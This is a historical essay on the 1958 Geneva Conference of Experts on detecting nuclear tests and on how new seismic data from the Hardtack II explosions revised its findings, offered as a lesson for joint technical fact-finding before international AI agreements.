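# Joint technical fact-finding before international AI agreements: lessons from the nuclear test-ban expert talks

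## The deadlock that led to expert talks, and the question for AI

In joint technical fact-finding, experts from rival parties examine evidence together and try to agree on findings their governments can use. They aim to produce a technical baseline, which is a set of measurements, methods and stated uncertainties that every party accepts as a starting point for negotiation. For artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether rival states can settle the technical facts this way before they negotiate limits, and whether doing so would help them.

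The question is relevant in late 2026 because governments, including those of the United States and China, are now discussing the risks of advanced AI with one another. They have not agreed on what AI models can do, or on how much one state could find out about another's AI work. Each would want to know both before accepting a limit on AI.

The closest precedent is a Cold War meeting in Geneva in July and August 1958, where scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met to work out how governments could monitor a ban on nuclear weapon tests. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call it the first case in which scientists were given an independent negotiating task that was labelled a technical investigation. The scientists agreed on a worldwide monitoring network, later known as the Geneva system. Five years later, the governments signed a treaty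 that did not cover underground tests.

Nuclear comparisons are common in the debate over AI, and many are loose. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating technology. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, sets out some common objections: states held most of the risky nuclear technology of the 1950s, whereas industry drives AI, and no event has shown the danger of AI the way Hiroshima showed the danger of the bomb. Röhrlich argues that history offers lessons but no blueprints. The test-ban talks offer one such lesson, in how hostile governments handled uncertain evidence, and it does not depend on AI being as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb.

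### Controls first or the ban first

From 1946 the United States held that an arms control agreement was worthless without an adequate way to check compliance. Physicists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence helped work out what a control system might look like. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and deal with controls afterwards. Negotiations on these terms went on until 1957 without producing an arms control agreement (Barth 1998, *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*).

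The order of inspections and a ban determined which side took the risk. If inspections came first, the Soviet government would give up some of its secrecy for a treaty that might never follow. Soviet officials said that such inspections would help American spies, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty, which covers every kind of test). If the ban came first, the United States would stop testing while the Soviet Union, a far more closed society, might continue in secret.

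A military dispute underlay the deadlock. Western strategy relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces, and several American officials suspected that the Soviet campaign against the bomb was meant to remove the West's nuclear advantage while keeping the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, gave them some grounds for this suspicion in September 1957, when he described a pause in testing as a first step towards prohibiting nuclear weapons altogether. Better technical knowledge could not have ended this dispute, though it could help with the narrower question of how much inspection a given promise required.

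### Why testing became the first step

Both governments eventually looked for a more limited agreement than general disarmament. A halt to nuclear testing had public support and seemed fairly easy to verify.

The public pressure came from fallout, the radioactive material that an open-air nuclear explosion scatters. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb as powerful as 15 million tons of TNT at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Fallout spread over about 7,000 square miles and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat; one man died and several others fell seriously ill. Within weeks, Prime Minister Nehru of India proposed a "standstill agreement" on testing. By January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had collected signatures from more than nine thousand scientists in 43 countries calling for an immediate agreement on testing.

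Nobody knew how dangerous the fallout was, and Jacobson and Stein think the range of estimates added to the alarm. The US Atomic Energy Commission published a report on fallout in 1955, but many people discounted it because the Commission ran the American weapons programme and was therefore an interested party. The United Nations then set up its own scientific committee, which took until June 1958 to publish its first findings. So even before the Geneva talks, governments had seen that one side's technical report might persuade few others, whatever its merits.

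The case that a test ban would be easy to check emerged most clearly in hearings that Senator Hubert Humphrey held in early 1958. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission told the senators that policing a halt to nuclear weapons production would take at least three thousand inspectors on Soviet territory. Existing stockpiles would be even harder to check, since a government could hide them and no one would know how large they had been to begin with. By contrast, Harold Stassen, until recently Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, thought eleven or twelve monitoring stations in the Soviet Union would be enough for a test ban. The physicist Jay Orear said twenty-five. Outside the hearings, the seismologist Frank Press warned that even a hundred stations might miss some explosions. The wide range of these estimates should have caused more concern than it did. American scientists had by then recorded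 only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test of 19 September 1957 in Nevada.

Diplomats had meanwhile narrowed their differences. A five-nation subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission met in London from March to September 1957, and on 14 June the Soviet delegation accepted a control system with posts on Soviet soil. It had previously argued that a test ban needed no international controls. The Western governments offered a temporary halt to testing while engineers built the system, although they still tied the halt to other disarmament measures. Britain also proposed a committee of technical experts to study how to supervise a limit on tests.

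Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet delegation accepted the British proposal, but Jacobson and Stein, who cite the record of the meetings, write that it refused to hold technical talks until governments had agreed on the length and conditions of a halt to testing. The second account fits better with what Khrushchev wrote the following spring. Either way, the forum soon collapsed. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Western package that autumn, and the Soviet Union walked out of the Disarmament Commission, complaining that Western allies dominated it.

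The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 changed who advised the American president. Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and moved a committee of outside scientists into the White House. Until then, most of the scientists with access to top officials had worked with the Atomic Energy Commission or the Defense Department, both of which opposed a test ban. Some of the newcomers thought that a ban would serve American interests and that a monitoring network could police it.

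### The letters of April and May 1958

With no forum left, the two governments argued by letter. The Soviet Union finished an intensive series of tests on 22 March 1958. Nine days later its legislature resolved to stop testing, but warned that the country might start again if the other powers did not stop too. The United States was about to begin a long series of its own. Nikita Khrushchev, the new head of the Soviet government, wrote to Eisenhower on 4 April, asking him to join the halt.

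In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 8 April, Eisenhower (1958) declined and made a counter-offer. Khrushchev had mentioned the "necessary" international control, and Eisenhower asked what control was necessary when a state could carry out some kinds of test in secret. He proposed that technicians from both sides start work on that question at once, before any agreement. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange records a telephone call that day in which Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wondered whether they were offering to study a test halt alone, without a matching study of weapons production. Eisenhower thought the matter "not an easy one", but they decided that control in any field would be a step forward.

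Dulles apparently drafted the letter himself and thought the Soviets were extremely unlikely to accept. He expected to gain in the propaganda contest whether or not they did. Jacobson and Stein conclude that officials in Washington treated the whole correspondence mainly as a way to persuade the public, and that nobody had planned what the United States would do if Khrushchev agreed.

On 22 April Khrushchev refused, arguing that experts could contribute nothing to disarmament until governments had reached agreement, and that a study of controls would only cause delay. Eisenhower replied on 28 April, in a second *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". He argued that if the practical side was worked out in advance, a treaty could begin to operate soon after ratification. The State Department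 had drafted this letter too, without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission.

Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, "in spite of our serious doubts", according to Time magazine. American officials could only guess at his reasons. The Soviet tests were complete, so a ban would now mainly restrict the American programme. It might also keep nuclear weapons from West Germany and China. And Eisenhower had hinted in his letter, for the first time, that the West might negotiate on testing separately from other disarmament, as the Soviet government had always wanted.

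The two sides had agreed to hold talks, but not on what the talks were for. As Richards and Zavales explain, Soviet officials took the phrase about "necessary preliminaries" to mean that the technical meeting was a formality before a treaty that was bound to follow. American officials took it to mean that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. Eisenhower's wording supports the Soviet reading fairly well, since a political decision has to be made before it can be put into effect. But the same letter reserved each side's position on how a test ban related to the rest of disarmament.

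Eisenhower tried to resolve the disagreement. On 24 May he wrote to Khrushchev again, calling the acceptance partial and asking for experts who would reach "scientific, not political, conclusions". On 10 June he wrote that the talks would take place "without commitment" on whether a test halt would be separate from other measures. When the experts left for Geneva, the Soviet government still insisted that agreement among them would commit governments to stop testing, and the American government still denied it.

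A precise mandate would probably have revived the old argument about which step came first, and the conference might never have happened. But the vague mandate also meant that every technical conclusion would have political implications that the American side, at least, had not prepared for. In early April, Hans Bethe, a physicist on the new White House committee, presented the main American study to the National Security Council. The meeting spent forty-five minutes on the subject, including about five on whether anyone could detect a secret test.

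### What the experts would have to measure

In his April letter, Eisenhower had described the technical problem as making sure each side would know if the other broke a promise to stop testing. This is verification, or judging whether another party is keeping an agreement. It depends on detection (noticing that an event has happened) and identification (telling what kind of event it was).

Bethe's report to the National Security Council shows that seismic stations can detect many events they cannot identify. The Soviet Union and China together had some 2,500 earth disturbances a year above a size that remains classified. Bethe's group expected about 45 well-placed stations to identify 88 per cent of them as earthquakes. The stations would detect the other 300 or so each year but could not identify them. Resolving each one would require an on-site inspection, a visit to the place of the suspicious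 event.

An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, usually measured in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and Rainier had a yield of 1.7 kt. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, not yield itself. From these waves, seismologists calculate a magnitude on a logarithmic scale, where one unit means a tenfold change in wave amplitude. Jacobson and Stein give the usual margin of error for small events as plus or minus 0.4, or a factor of about 2.5 in amplitude. Estimating yield from magnitude was even harder. Bethe's group warned that scientists did not know the relationship well enough, and that an explosion in compressible ground might produce a much weaker signal than Rainier had.

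The group also disagreed about how good a system needed to be. Its report called for about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China. The CIA member thought far fewer would be enough, because the risk of being caught would still deter Soviet leaders from any significant programme of secret tests. More seismic data would not have settled this question, because it was a judgement about how Soviet leaders would behave.

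For AI, the nearest thing to yield is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It measures the size of the effort but is an imperfect guide to the result, because a developer with better data or methods can get a more capable model from the same compute. Testers use a capability evaluation, a test run under stated conditions, to measure what a model can do. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort and tools testers use to bring out a model's full abilities, so two honest teams may test the same model and report different results. Detection might mean noticing that a rival is training a large model, and identification might mean telling what sort of model it is.

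### Three claims to keep apart

Eisenhower's argument for technical talks combined several claims that need different kinds of evidence. The most basic is that experts from rival states can reach joint findings at all. A signed report is some evidence of this. But delegates can also agree by choosing words that each government will read in its own way, as the two leaders had just done in their letters, so testing the claim also requires looking at how the experts reached their conclusions and what they left out.

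Another claim is that the findings last. The 1958 experts had to generalise about underground explosions from a single test, Rainier. Jacobson and Stein doubt that political leaders understood that later discoveries might therefore change the answer unpredictably. If a finding proves wrong after negotiators have relied on it, they may be worse off than if they had never had it, because the side that asks for a revision looks as though it is backing out.

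Another claim is that joint findings make an agreement more likely. Eisenhower thought it almost obvious that two governments would be better placed to reach a treaty if they shared an understanding of what they could detect. Khrushchev predicted that expert talks would delay one. This claim is the hardest to test because no one can rerun the negotiations without the experts. In these letters, neither man raised the possibility that the technical talks would succeed but the political dispute would continue as a dispute about seismology.

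## How the 1958 Conference of Experts reached agreed findings

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and, after thirty sessions, produced a single report that both sides accepted.

### The delegates and their instructions

James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western team. Officials in Washington had chosen its three American members to balance opinion on a test ban. Fisk was considered neutral. Robert Bacher, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, mildly favoured a ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore, opposed one. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had first asked for Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, but accepted Lawrence when others objected to Teller. Lawrence fell ill and went home partway through the conference. Jacobson and Stein report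 that the other Livermore scientists kept in touch with Teller by cable and telephone. Britain sent William Penney and John Cockcroft, and urged them to help reach an agreement.

Yevgeni Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation, which included the Nobel prize-winning chemist Nikolai Semenov and a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions but plainly had a large part in deciding the Eastern position. The State Department sent only three junior officers, as advisers. Herbert Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Polish, Czechoslovak and Romanian delegates presented papers that their Soviet colleagues had apparently written. Scoville advised the Western delegation and wrote the fullest insider account of the conference, for official readers. He had also been the CIA member of Hans Bethe's panel, the one who thought a small network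 would deter cheating, so he was inclined from the start to think well of what the conference achieved.

Dulles told reporters on 10 June that the experts' job was purely technical. "I do not anticipate that there will be any need for political guidance," he said. But he also suggested that they might have to judge whether a system with a 75 per cent chance of catching a violation was good enough. That is a political judgement, since it depends on how much risk a government will accept. Several scientists had urged the administration to name the largest explosion it could safely miss, but it had not done so. One of the few political instructions the Americans did receive was that the network must eventually cover China. Because Washington did not recognise China's government, they could not name the country and had to ask for a "worldwide" system.

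The experts spent the first two days on the old question of whether agreement among them would commit governments to stop testing. The Western side refused to promise this in advance. The Soviet delegates asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then gave way. Technical discussion began on 4 July.

### The evidence from Rainier

The American delegation had little more than five weeks to prepare and relied heavily on the work of Bethe's panel, which had no seismologist. Richards and Zavales write that the panel wanted 24 stations in the Soviet Union, but the panel's declassified report to the National Security Council, which is the better source, gives a figure of about 70 in the Soviet Union and China, plus another 30 or so elsewhere.

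Rainier was still the only contained underground explosion the experts could study, and it was a poor basis for estimates. Its designers wanted to find out whether they could test some weapons without fallout, and they prepared the shot quickly, with few instruments. Volunteer seismological stations detected it out to about 650 miles. Two more distant stations also recorded it, the farthest at Fairbanks, Alaska, about 2,350 miles away. Probably no one in Fairbanks would have noticed the signal if the Atomic Energy Commission had not announced the test beforehand, because the station's record for that day contains many others of about the same size. The Commission first gave the maximum detection range as 250 miles and corrected the figure after seismologists protested.

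The experts had to estimate from this one event how strong a signal would be at other yields and distances. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee published widely varying answers from 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists to a questionnaire on detecting underground explosions. Some wrote that detection was possible, some that it was possible in certain cases, and some that existing knowledge did not allow a general answer.

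### Sound, debris and radio signals

The experts went through the detection methods one at a time and drafted a conclusion on each.

The experts agreed that, with enough listening posts, the pressure wave from a one-kiloton explosion in the air would be detectable at altitudes up to 30 kilometres and perhaps 50. Sound carries much further in the oceans, where instruments could pick up even small explosions from 10,000 kilometres away. But meteors and volcanoes sometimes produce similar signals, so a control post (a staffed monitoring station) would also need other evidence.

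Radioactive debris is the only conclusive proof of a nuclear explosion. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could collect debris from a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere 5 to 20 days afterwards. Aircraft could collect it within two to five days, which would let analysts determine the time and place of the explosion more precisely.

An explosion on or above the ground also gives off gamma rays that produce a radio pulse. Beyond about 1,000 kilometres, the pulse was hard to distinguish from lightning. A violator might also shield the explosion to prevent the pulse. An American scientist said that his colleagues had managed this, but admitted under questioning that their explosion had been 75 feet underground. The Soviet delegates found this very funny. They never fully accepted that shielding would work, even after the Americans presented data from an explosion on a tower.

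Neither side offered any experience of detecting explosions above 30 kilometres, so the experts discussed detection by satellite and by disturbances in the upper atmosphere but recommended no equipment for either. They still argued over the wording one Saturday from ten in the morning until after eight at night. Scoville thinks the Soviet delegates feared that the radio equipment the West preferred would be useful for spying. Fisk gave way at the next session, and Fedorov complained that the Soviet team had spent all Sunday writing papers to refute him.

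None of these methods helps with a deep underground explosion whose debris stays buried. For that the experts had only seismic waves.

### The first-motion rule

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, therefore arrives everywhere as a compression, and the ground's initial movement, called the first motion, is upward at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, compressing the ground in some directions and stretching it in others, so the first motion is usually downward at some stations. A clear downward first motion at even one station shows that the event was not an explosion.

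An upward first motion is much less informative, because explosions produce it but earthquakes also produce it at many stations. The Western experts therefore required clear readings from at least five stations placed around the event. As a simplified example, suppose that half the stations around an earthquake record an upward first motion, and that each reading is independent of the others. A reading from one station would fail to identify the earthquake half the time, while readings from five stations would all fail only about one time in 32. Readings from real stations are not independent in this way, but using several still reduces the chance of failing to identify an earthquake.

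The rule can identify earthquakes, but it cannot prove that an event of any size was an explosion, because the accused state can always claim it was an earthquake that happened to push the ground upwards at every station. As Scoville points out, proof would require an on-site inspection.

The conference also assumed that for a reading to be clear, the first swing of the instrument had to be at least twice as large as the background noise, a margin that some scientists had always thought too small. If noise hides the first upward swing, an analyst may mistake the downward swing that follows for the first motion and classify an explosion as an earthquake.

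This rule largely determined the size of the network. Seismic waves weaken with distance, so the smaller the explosion, the closer the posts must be to detect it. Because the posts have to cover an area, halving the distance between them takes about four times as many.

### From 650 posts to 170

Fedorov made the first proposal, which was for 100 to 110 control posts. He had apparently based their spacing on acoustic detection, which works over longer distances than seismic detection. Existing national seismic stations would help identify earthquakes, and analysts would use other features of the seismic record as well as first motion.

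The Western scientists considered first motion the only proven criterion for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. They also would not rely on stations run entirely by the country under suspicion, because a technician could switch a few wires and make a seismograph record an upward movement as a downward one, disguising an explosion as an earthquake. The Western scientists estimated that Fedorov's network would detect and identify only 5 per cent of 1 kt underground explosions, 50 per cent of 5 kt ones and 90 per cent of 20 kt ones.

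Two American physicists, Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a stricter standard of 90 per cent at 1 kiloton, with first motion recorded at five stations, would require about 650 posts. The Soviet side had insisted on 1 kiloton as the basis for discussion, but Fedorov made it obvious that his government would not accept such a network, which would have put many posts on Soviet soil.

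On 5 August Penney read out a new Western plan with about 170 land posts and several ships. It used the same seismic reasoning as the plan for 650 posts, but aimed for good identification of explosions of 5 kt and above. Scoville writes that the Soviet method would have required 130 posts to meet this standard, and that the Soviet delegates accepted the Western figure shortly before the end of the conference. Nobody had learned anything new about seismic waves between the two plans. The number fell from 650 to 170 because the delegates chose to let smaller explosions go unidentified, and neither the American nor the British government had told them this was acceptable.

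Fisk tried to return the choice to the governments by suggesting a report that listed all three systems with the strengths and limits of each. Fedorov would consider only a report with a single system, which would commit governments much more firmly. Fisk then tried desperately to find out from Washington whether Penney's system was an acceptable risk, but could not get an answer.

The administration was still arguing about what it wanted. On 30 July Dulles had received a message from Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposing either to limit each side's fallout or to ban tests that spread fallout beyond the test site and allow underground tests. (The second idea is close to the 1963 treaty.) State Department staff thought the proposal would be an illogical sequel to the Geneva talks and would give the Soviet Union an easy way to avoid inspection, according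 to the papers that accompany *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President’s Special Assistant*. Killian, the president's science adviser, replied on 6 August, the day after Penney spoke. He wrote that the choice depended on what the United States was trying to achieve, and that the president and the National Security Council would have to make it.

After three informal meetings at which nobody kept records, the experts agreed on 11 August to recommend a system closely modelled on Penney's.

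### What the experts agreed

The Geneva system would have 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships. Of the land posts, 100 to 110 would be on continents and the rest on islands. Posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and up to 3,500 kilometres apart in quiet ocean areas. Each post would need about 30 specialists. Scoville expected 15 to 20 of the posts to be in the Soviet Union.

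The experts concluded that the system would have a "good probability" of detecting and identifying explosions down to 1 kt in the atmosphere and the open ocean. It would also have a good probability of recording the signal from a 1 kt underground explosion, but identifying the source would be much harder. The system would identify about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes with signals equivalent to 5 kt as natural, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kt. That would leave 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, with signals equivalent to about 5 kt, that seismic signals alone could not distinguish from explosions.

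Richards and Zavales identify 20 as the Soviet estimate and 100 as the American one, so the range is not a margin of error. If these events were the unidentified tenth, the Soviet figure implies about 200 such earthquakes a year and the American figure about 1,000. The experts had not resolved this fivefold difference and had instead written both numbers into the finding.

### What changed the Soviet position

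Scoville gives a clear example of the Soviet delegates changing their position because of data. They had calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion in the air, and had put long ranges into a draft conclusion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 records of actual tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. After some discussion, the Soviet side accepted the Western draft with minor changes. This was especially striking because Soviet delegates usually argued from theory. Semenov, for example, once suggested that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories.

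The agreement on aircraft was at least partly a bargain, although Scoville also presents it as a victory for sound technical argument. The Western side wanted aircraft to collect debris. The Soviet side insisted that ground posts were enough, but could not produce data to support this. When Fedorov asked for examples of explosions that aircraft had detected and ground stations had missed, two American scientists named two small ones in Nevada, though they added that speed mattered more. Several weeks later the Soviet delegates accepted sampling flights, but over national territory a country could use its own aircraft, on routes set in advance, with foreign observers on board. So the Soviet Union conceded the principle after the West had dropped most of what would have made the flights useful for spying. The wording on flights was also the only wording that the Western scientists sent to Washington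 for approval.

Accounts of the seismic talks also differ. Scoville recalls that the Rainier data gradually convinced the Soviet scientists how hard identification was, and that they then accepted the Western conclusions. Jacobson and Stein, who compared the conference record with the final report, describe a compromise that was considerably more optimistic than the original American presentation but still consistent with the Rainier data. Both accounts may be right, since the Soviet side accepted the five-station rule while the Americans made concessions on how well the method would perform.

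Neither side would reveal how well its own detection system worked, and the Western scientists used mainly public data. Late in the conference, Fedorov announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, and he gave the time of each. The Atomic Energy Commission had announced only 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed, so Western scientists concluded that his list came from some source other than the methods under discussion, possibly from ships listening to American communications.

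Scoville counts three major political concessions by the Soviet Union: the sampling flights, the control posts on its territory, and the principle that inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event. He concludes that the Soviet government did not intend to test in secret. If it had, he argues, its delegates would have welcomed a less sensitive system, but they pressed for one that worked down to 1 kt. The concessions are good evidence that the Soviet Union wanted an agreed report. The argument about sensitivity is weaker, because Western estimates implied that the network Fedorov proposed would have identified only one in twenty 1 kt explosions.

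### What the report left open

The experts gave little attention to deliberate evasion. Bethe presented a paper arguing that a violator could not greatly weaken the seismic signal of an underground explosion by changing how it was set off. Within months, other physicists showed that this was possible, through a technique called decoupling. Latter and Doyle Northrup of the Defense Department discussed shielding, and Brown listed other ways to make an explosion hard to identify. The Soviet delegates belittled these presentations. The final report mentions the points made by Latter, Northrup and Brown only in passing.

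The experts also did not settle who could order an inspection. The Western side first proposed that any unexplained signal above a certain size should automatically lead to an inspection. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The experts wrote that the international control organ "can send an inspection group" to the site of an event that it could not identify. An American could read this as a right to inspect every such event, while a Soviet official could read it as allowing the commission to refuse.

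The experts also left it unclear how much an inspection would achieve. The network would locate an event to within about five miles, leaving inspectors nearly 80 square miles to search. They would look for fresh tunnels and signs of activity, and might then have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. At Rainier, investigators who knew exactly where the explosion had occurred still needed more than two months to find any radioactive material. The experts did not settle how the posts would be staffed either. Fedorov suggested that one or two controllers from the other side would be enough at each post. The Western scientists declined to discuss this because it was political, although they had objected to national seismic stations because the host's staff could tamper with the instruments.

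The report had no procedure for revising its findings. The experts wrote that the capabilities of each of the four main methods would most likely improve, but they did not provide for new data that made detection look harder. Bethe's panel had seen the need for more evidence and had recommended further nuclear tests to study how explosions produce seismic waves. It had also suggested that any future international authority carry out its own tests to improve detection.

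### Teller's objection

Before the conference met, Teller argued in a book and an article published early in 1958 that a test ban would bind honest governments and leave dishonest ones free to cheat. This was his main objection, and he compared a ban to Prohibition, when bootleggers had beaten the police. After the conference, he and other critics complained that the experts had ignored deliberate evasion and not stated the system's limits strongly enough.

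The usual reply was the deterrence argument that Bethe's panel had considered in March, that monitoring only has to make cheating too risky to attempt. The panel had added that the risk would grow quickly with repeated tests. For example, if each secret test carried a 30 per cent chance of exposure, a series of five would carry a chance of about 83 per cent. Scoville applied the same reasoning to the Geneva system, arguing that no violator could feel safe because inspectors would visit the unidentified events of 5 kt and above and a random selection of smaller ones. American intelligence analysts had judged in December 1957 that a Soviet government with an overriding need to test would probably denounce a ban openly if the risk of detection was reasonably high.

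This answers Teller fairly well on large explosions and long test programmes, but less well on a single small test or a method of concealment nobody had yet thought of. It also depends on inspectors reaching the site, and the wording the delegates had agreed on left open whether they would. Teller was right that evasion had received too little study, although the experts had not ignored it altogether.

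His complaint about the system's limits applies better to the publicity than to the report. The experts' communiqué described a "workable and effective control system" as technically feasible "with certain capabilities and limitations". The public had begun to expect more than that before the conference ended. On 31 July, five days before Penney presented his plan, the British MP Frank Allaun cited reports of almost complete agreement that scientists could detect all tests (Hansard, 1958). The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, called effective supervision of a test ban "technically possible", and thought this all the more important because Soviet experts agreed. That sentence did not mention the limitations. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave readers much the same account when the findings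 were published on 30 August.

Eisenhower offered to begin treaty negotiations on 31 October and to stop American tests for a year from that date. This left the United States two more months to test. Its autumn series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions that seismologists could compare with Rainier.

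## How new seismic data changed the findings

Hardtack II gave American seismologists their first chance to check what the experts had inferred from Rainier. The series ran in Nevada from 12 September to 30 October 1958. The Defense Nuclear Agency's official history lists 37 events, of which 19 were weapons tests and 18 were safety experiments. Very few were useful for studying seismic detection.

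### Two usable explosions

Jacobson and Stein count eight underground explosions. The *Summary Report of Strong-Motion Measurements, Underground Nuclear Detonations* covers six, all in tuff, a volcanic rock. Four of the six had yields of about 13 to 155 tons, less than a tenth of Rainier's. Only Logan, a 5 kt explosion on 16 October, and Blanca, on 30 October, produced enough seismic data for a proper analysis. Blanca was the last American shot before the treaty talks opened in Geneva the next day.

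Most accounts give Blanca's yield as 19 kt, but a later official list gives 22 kt. The difference hardly matters here. By the yield-magnitude relationship American scientists were using, it amounts to about 0.04 magnitude units, a tenth of the usual margin of error for events of this size.

The small sample was a more serious problem. Seismologists now had good data from three explosions instead of one, and all three had taken place at the same site in the same kind of rock.

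### From a weaker signal to more earthquakes

The seismic waves from the new explosions had only about 60 per cent of the amplitude that scientists had predicted from the Rainier data. This suggested that these data were misleading, and the station records showed how.

The original magnitude for Rainier, 4.25, came from seven stations near the test site. The same seven gave magnitudes of 5.0 for Blanca and 4.6 for Logan, while a larger group of seventeen stations that included them gave 4.8 and 4.4. The original seven were therefore reading about 0.2 too high. Three other stations at similar distances had not detected Rainier, and the analysts had left them out of the average. This is an easy mistake to make with a faint signal, and it raises the average because the stations that record the signal tend to be the ones where it happens to be strong. American scientists revised Rainier's magnitude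 to 4.06. A separate study, *Surface Motions From Underground Explosions*, put it at 4.1.

Even a small revision in magnitude changes the earthquake count considerably, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. As a rule of thumb, the number of earthquakes above a given magnitude rises about tenfold for each unit that the magnitude falls. A fall of 0.19 therefore multiplies the number by 10^0.19, or about 1.5. If 1,000 earthquakes a year had seemed at least as large as a certain explosion, the new figure would be about 1,500. The American government estimated that the number had roughly doubled.

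The other finding was that first motion at distances beyond 2,000 kilometres was weaker, relative to the rest of the signal, than the experts had expected. American scientists concluded that a reliable reading needed a first motion at least three times as large as the background noise, rather than twice.

By a rough calculation, these changes together meant that an explosion needed about four times the yield to give a usable reading at the same station. If the signal is only 0.6 times as strong as expected and has to stand 1.5 times as far above the noise, the explosion needs 2.5 times the amplitude (1.5 ÷ 0.6). American scientists assumed that amplitude grew more slowly than yield, roughly as its two-thirds power. On that assumption, 2.5 times the amplitude requires about four times the yield, or 20 kt instead of 5 kt. The seismologists, using a more elaborate analysis, also concluded that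 what the experts had said about 5 kt would "apply more nearly to about 20 KT".

At 5 kt, the number of unidentified earthquakes rose much faster than the total. By the American figures of 1958, the network would have left 100 of about 1,000 such earthquakes a year unidentified. If the total doubles to 2,000 and the network can identify only half, 1,000 remain unidentified. The American delegation told the Geneva conference that the number of unidentified earthquakes would increase "by a factor of 10 or more", which would turn the experts' range of 20 to 100 into 200 to 1,000.

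Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis, told a Senate subcommittee on 28 January 1959 that he estimated 700 to 3,000 ambiguous events a year. This was the second official American estimate made public within a month, and it was about three times the first. Later data showed it to be far too high. Jacobson and Stein report that Romney put 100 to 600 of these events in the Soviet Union and China; Richards and Zavales give 100 to 500. Romney also said that the increase was closer to fifteenfold than tenfold, but fifteen times the experts' range would be 300 to 1,500, so his figures cannot have come from that factor alone.

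### The meeting of 30 December

In late November, the scientists who made the first analysis spent an hour in Geneva briefing James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation to the treaty talks, and his British counterpart, David Ormsby-Gore. The scientists thought the results were within experimental error, and neither they nor the diplomats saw much significance in them.

They were right about the error, because the usual margin of 0.4 was about twice the change in Rainier's magnitude. But an error of that size could also raise or lower the estimated number of matching earthquakes by a factor of 2.5. The 1958 finding had been this uncertain from the start, and the new explosions made that hard to ignore.

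A panel of seismologists and then the President's Science Advisory Committee, the group of outside scientists that Killian chaired, reviewed the analysis and took it more seriously. Some committee members later felt they had approved it too quickly. On 23 December the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to Christian Herter, who was standing in for Dulles as secretary of state. It argued that the system was probably much worse at detecting underground explosions than scientists had thought, and it proposed negotiating a ban on atmospheric tests first.

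Herter called senior officials together a week later, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the discussion. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts in the summer, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. But he warned that much uncertainty remained and that further tests could move the estimates in either direction. He also thought that the way Western scientists had presented Rainier in Geneva left them free to reopen the question.

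John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether more small explosions would now escape detection. Fisk replied that somewhat more would, but that the data showed little change in detection and a significant change in identification. This was less alarming than the account in the Commission's letter, because inspectors only need a network to detect an event, not identify it, to know where to look.

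The officials agreed that the United States had to raise the matter, but they worried about who would hear of it first. McCone said some journalists already knew about the data. Gordon Gray, a White House official, thought the government also had an obligation to the American public, who regarded the experts' report as authoritative. Killian wanted an announcement very soon. Herter insisted on telling the Soviet delegation first, because publishing the data beforehand would cast doubt on American motives. McCone agreed to risk a leak, although he expected trouble from Congress if one occurred.

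They decided that Wadsworth would ask for an informal meeting on Monday 5 January, where Romney would explain the data. Wadsworth would then propose a joint working group of experts. On Tuesday, the government would publish the results as facts, without drawing conclusions. An agenda paper for the meeting had also suggested joint American, British and Soviet underground tests to collect more data.

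Wadsworth expected the Soviet delegates to be suspicious at first but thought they would probably accept the data as accurate. Spurgeon Keeny, of Killian's staff, was more hopeful. The Western draft treaty required inspecting every unidentified event above 5 kt and a fifth of the smaller ones. Keeny thought that once the Soviet side saw how many inspections this now implied, it would be willing to look for ways to reduce the number.

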